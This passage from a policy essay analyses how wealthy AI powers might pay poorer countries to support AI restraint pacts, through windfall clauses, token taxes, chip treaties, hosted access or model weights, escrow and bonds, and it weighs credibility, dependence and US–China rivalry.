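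A negotiator should be careful about accepting cheap access in exchange for signing, because it may arrive anyway. Prices for a given level of performance have been falling fast and developers want more customers, so a subsidy that looks generous at signing could be worth very little three years later. A guarantee that the service will continue would hold its value better, especially after the hold on Fable 5. According to Tanner and colleagues, many members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance, are seeking reassurance that their service will continue.

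*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves poorly. Users would then depend on an institution in which their own government had a say. But unless the institution could train frontier models itself, it would depend on whoever supplied them.

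Users of an open-weight model keep their copies, but they still need chips, data and engineers to run it well. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, writes in a foreword to Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, that "open" describes a system's licence, while "public good" describes who benefits from it. No AI system has obtained formal recognition under the UN-backed standard for digital public goods, although the standard has existed for years.

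### A share of the proceeds

Cash is more flexible than chips or subscriptions because a government that needs nurses more than AI can spend the money on nurses. Under the Windfall Clause, which researchers proposed in 2019, AI companies would commit in advance to donating part of any profits above a very high threshold. If the threshold were 1 percent of world output, a company would owe nothing until its annual profits exceeded $1 trillion. Anthropic's annualized revenue in June 2026 was less than a twentieth of that.

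Companies would make the clause's promise while the profits are still remote and the promise costs them little. They may be less willing to keep it once they have the profits. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for its non-profit parent. Dennis and colleagues reported that the company was planning to abandon this arrangement to attract investors, and it did so in October 2025.

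The Windfall Clause is also a poor reward for supporting restraint. A pact that slows frontier AI makes a trillion-dollar profit less likely, or at least later. A poor country that supported a pause in return for a share of the windfall would therefore be helping to reduce its own expected payment.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that language models process and developers bill for. The user's own country would collect the tax. At a rate of 10 percent, a developer that billed a customer in Peru $1 for tokens would owe Peru's government 10 cents, wherever the data centre was. Developers could understate the number of tokens, so cloud companies would check the count. The same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. A flat tax per token would be unfair to speakers of those languages,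 so Irwin and colleagues want rates that vary.

The revenue might be smaller than finance ministers hope. In an earlier example, firms replaced $100 million of wages with a $40 million AI subscription, and their government lost $20 million in tax. A 10 percent token tax on the subscription would recover $4 million. But Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt services that businesses sell to each other, so this subscription would probably bring in nothing. A firm that ran a downloaded model on its own machines would have no token bill to tax, a problem they leave for further research.

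Still, unlike any form of aid, the tax does not require the government to wait for foreign donors to pay. It only needs the suppliers' governments not to retaliate. Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A promise from Washington to tolerate taxes on AI use could therefore be a valuable concession and would cost the US Treasury very little.

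### Chips in return for rules

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a closer copy of the nuclear bargain. An International AI Agency would monitor whether each country properly regulated frontier training, through risk assessments, security standards and audits of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would promote access to the technology. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a country without certified regulation could not import the most advanced AI chips. Each chip would have an identity number in a register, and auditors would make random checks.

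Belfield points out that each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, so a chip treaty would have fewer sellers to police. The plan assumes that AI progress will keep depending mainly on more computing power. Belfield accepts that it would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training across scattered sites made large data centres less important.

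A country that already buys Nvidia's best chips would join to keep its access, not to gain more. If B would lose 2 units by refusing, because A would stop selling it chips, B will sign pact 1 without payment, since signing loses it only 1. But B ends up worse off than it was before anyone proposed the pact. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use access this way to pressure weaker ones into policies against their interests. Threatening to withdraw access may secure signatures for less money than aid does, but B will have good reason to look for another supplier and leave the pact when it finds one.

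### What is a promise worth?

Under pact 1, B bears its costs whether or not A keeps its promise to pay 2 units. If *q* is the probability that A pays, B can expect a gain of

2*q* − 1,

which is positive only if *q* is more than one half. A can make up for some distrust by promising more. If it promises *T* units, *q* has to be more than 1/*T*. But A gains only 6 units from the pact and would not willingly pay more than that, so no promise it would want to keep can persuade B if *q* is below one sixth. Larger promises are also more tempting to break, which means that *q* probably falls as *T* rises.

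Delay weakens the promise further. If B discounts the future at 10 percent a year, a payment of 2 units in ten years is worth about 0.8 today. B would turn down pact 1 on those terms even if it trusted A completely.

B may also lose more from a broken promise than the missing payment. Dennis and colleagues note that countries that plan around promised benefits could be more vulnerable after losing them than they were before. Suppose B rebuilds its hospitals' systems around A's hosted model. It gains 2 units if the service continues but loses 3 if A cuts it off. B's expected gain from signing is now 5*q* − 4, which is positive only if *q* is more than 0.8.

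Future AI wealth is a poor form of payment by all these measures. Nobody knows how large it will be or when it will come. The shareholders of the companies that earn it, and the voters in the countries that tax it, may not feel bound by an old promise to Malawi. In 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's longstanding aid target of 0.7 percent of national income. If A has become immensely powerful by the time the payment is due, B will also have no way to punish it for refusing, which is again Fearon's problem of promises.

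### Firmer ways to pay

A could pay all 2 units at the start, but B might take them and later ignore the pact. Paying in instalments can reduce the risk to both sides. If A pays 0.2 units a year for ten years while B's costs arise at the same pace, neither can lose much before it notices that the other has stopped keeping its side. Each instalment would have to be somewhat larger than 0.2 units for the total to be worth 2 units today, because the payments are spread over ten years.

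With escrow, a neutral body holds A's money and releases it when inspectors confirm that B has complied. This protects B if A's government changes and protects A if B cheats. Escrow still requires verification, because inspectors must be able to tell whether B has complied.

The UN report's "AI development bonds" would let a fund spend money before donors have paid it. If donors pledge $100 million a year for ten years and investors accept 4 percent interest, the fund can raise about $811 million immediately. Bondholders would then bear most of the risk of a broken pledge instead of clinics. Investors would demand higher interest if they doubted the donors would pay, so the interest rate would give everyone an estimate of *q*.

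Dennis and colleagues describe another idea, in which a public body buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends internationally. Shares the body already owns are safer than a promise of future donations, and they would rise in value if AI made its owners very rich. But they would lose value if governments agreed on a pause, so they work better as insurance against an AI boom than as payment for preventing one.

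A data centre in Nairobi is harder to take back than a subscription. But the data centre still needs replacement chips and software updates, and its foreign owner may answer to a foreign government. Training people creates a benefit that nobody can switch off, but those people can move abroad. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India stayed there in 2022.

### When access spreads the danger

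B can rely most on access that the supplier cannot withdraw, but this is often the access that worries A most, because the supplier could not withdraw it from criminals either.

| What B receives | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Who could misuse it? | What could B build with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes, within hours | Users who get round the safeguards, until the developer blocks them | Applications, on the supplier's terms |
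| Model weights | No | Anyone with a copy who removes the safeguards | Its own adapted models |
| Finished products, such as a screening tool or a medicine | Medicines no, online tools yes | Few people, because each product does one job | Very little |

Suppose A gives B the weights of a strong model, which are worth 3 units to B and free for A to copy. The release also makes attacks more likely, and each state loses *d* units in expected damage. Pact 1 then gives A 6 − *d* and B 2 − *d*. B will sign if *d* is less than 2. If *d* is greater, the damage outweighs what B gains by signing. The attacks would also harm other countries, although A and B might leave that harm out of their calculation.

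The damage from releasing a model's weights depends on what attackers already have. If they can download a similar model elsewhere, another release adds little danger, but it is also worth little to B. B would gain most from the weights of models better than any it can already get, and these are also the most dangerous to release. Delaying the release helps somewhat, since network defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers get a copy. A delay would help less with biological weapons, because protecting people against them takes longer than fixing software.

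Hosted access gives developers more control, because they can limit how far users modify a model, watch for misuse and tighten safeguards after a mistake. To reassure users, a treaty could narrow the reasons for which a supplier may cut a country off, and require it to keep an older and safer model running during a dispute. The United States might accept these terms more readily for Canada than for Pakistan.

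Another risk is that a country could use shared data centres to train a model that the pact forbids. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could sort customers' computing jobs and look for signs of a large training run. Chip designers might eventually build controls into the hardware, though this needs much more research.

Sharing finished products comes closest to being both reliable and safe. A new malaria drug does not contain the model that helped design it, and no AI company can make it stop working. Donors could encourage such products with prizes, or by promising in advance to buy them. This would help patients a great deal, but it would not satisfy a government that wants its own AI industry.

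Sharing tools that detect outbreaks early, or find weaknesses in a bank's software, also protects the giver, because these tools reduce dangers that cross borders. The United States already shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, because a collision would threaten everyone's satellites. But thieves can also use software that finds weaknesses in a bank's systems, which is why foreign partners had to wait for Mythos 5.

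### Two rival offers

Developing countries can already choose between Chinese and American offers. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. China presents it as a way to help countries build AI capability at home, and *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) describes a wider Chinese package of training and infrastructure. At the same conference, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said countries had to be able to seize AI's opportunities before anyone regulated it.

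Experts at a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. They saw few high-level signatories, no Western countries and few African ones. They thought open-weight models were a more important form of Chinese help than anything China's diplomats had promised. But Chinese companies have commercial reasons to keep more of their models closed, and some have begun to do so.

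Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its June summit. Ten were new: the EU and three of its member states, Kazakhstan, and five Latin American countries. None of the ten is a low-income country. The alliance's fund was preparing three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. The money would go towards a system to track chips and minerals and speed them through customs, starting with Panama's ports. This may help Panama, but it offers nothing to a clinic in Bangladesh. Experts at the summit thought the fund too small for its ambitions, though it will probably get more money.

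Neither group seems to ask its members to limit AI. At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries issued a statement supporting a "pro-growth" approach. China and the United States are competing for customers, influence and minerals, and a country can join either group without making any concession that matters for safety.

The competition could still affect what a restraint agreement would have to offer. If China gives B something worth 1.5 units whether or not B signs A's pact, B's choice stays the same. If B can get it only by staying out, A's payment of 2 is no longer enough, because B would gain 1 unit by signing and 1.5 by refusing. A would have to pay more than 2.5. A deal would still be possible, because A gains 6 from the pact.

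Countries with ports, minerals or large markets are best placed to profit from such bidding. India can belong to Pax Silica and still use Chinese open-weight models. Separate deals may divide poorer countries, as bilateral health deals may already have done in the pandemic talks. A government that accepts a training centre from China or a customs system from the United States has less reason to hold out with its neighbours for something better. Suppliers could also demand exclusivity, which would remove the freedom to switch that makes a second offer valuable.

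Chatham House suggests that groups of countries pool their computing power and expertise to depend less on the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that countries other than those two build frontier models together. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries, but says that keeping up would probably take far more investment. A third frontier project would give its members a better alternative to American or Chinese terms. It would also add a competitor to the race and another government that would have to consent to any limit on training.

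### Help that keeps countries dependent

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) doubt that poorer countries would gain much from sharing on terms set by the United States and China, the leaders in AI. They argue that such sharing is likely to reinforce American and Chinese power, because the two countries decide what to share and will use it to win allies, much as they use foreign aid. Sharing may also keep poorer countries dependent, and talk of "benefits" can hide how much of the profit came from other people's data and work. Wiaterek and Snoeij cite pandemic products and space technology, where international promises to share did little to change who controlled the technology.

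The criticism applies most clearly to hosted models and is less convincing for cash, medicines or a downloaded model. One way to express it is that B needs a higher value of *q* once its hospitals rely on A. Dependence is also a matter of degree. A clinic with no doctor may reasonably prefer a diagnostic service that could disappear to having none, provided that it keeps a way to work without the service.

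Wiaterek and Snoeij want countries with bargaining power to demand better terms on behalf of others, and name India as a candidate because technology companies need its market. India might do this, or it might use its market to get better terms for itself.

Making access to AI conditional on signing a treaty also raises a moral problem. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped create it. They begin with the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who kept the obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations while mothers and babies died. If AI became as important to survival as the forceps, withholding it from a country until its government signed a treaty would look like what the Chamberlens did.

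A side payment can change a government's decision only if the government would not get it without signing. It might be sensible to give everyone basic health and education tools, whether or not their government signs, and to bargain with extra computing power, investment or money. Negotiators would have less to offer, but patients would not lose a treatment because their government had refused to sign.

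### The dispute that aid cannot reach

Transfers to poor countries would not settle the dispute between the United States and China over who leads. In the earlier example, the leader refused a ceiling and the follower refused a freeze because each expected to do better by racing. A fund for Malawi, whatever its size, would not change either expectation.

The two rivals could share with each other, but they would have to choose carefully what to share. Dennis and colleagues point to models of competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap and tempts the follower to race harder. Sharing the winner's profits instead makes losing less painful. An American promise to share future AI income with China might therefore reduce the pressure to race if China believed it, but China would have even more reason than B to doubt it. Dennis and colleagues also think that a United States far ahead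 of its rivals might offer them limited benefits to reassure them that their basic interests were safe. That seems more plausible once a country has won than while a competitor is close behind.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes ending the race through a global moratorium, with one international project continuing the work and all signatories sharing the benefits. This could be a very good bargain for most countries, since they had no prospect of winning the race. But the United States and China would have to give up their own frontier projects and agree on who controlled the international one.

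If they ever agreed on a limit, payments to other countries would become more useful. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have data centres where developers might try to get round the limit, so compensating both countries for turning that business away could be worth the cost. Malawi could offer much less in return for payment.
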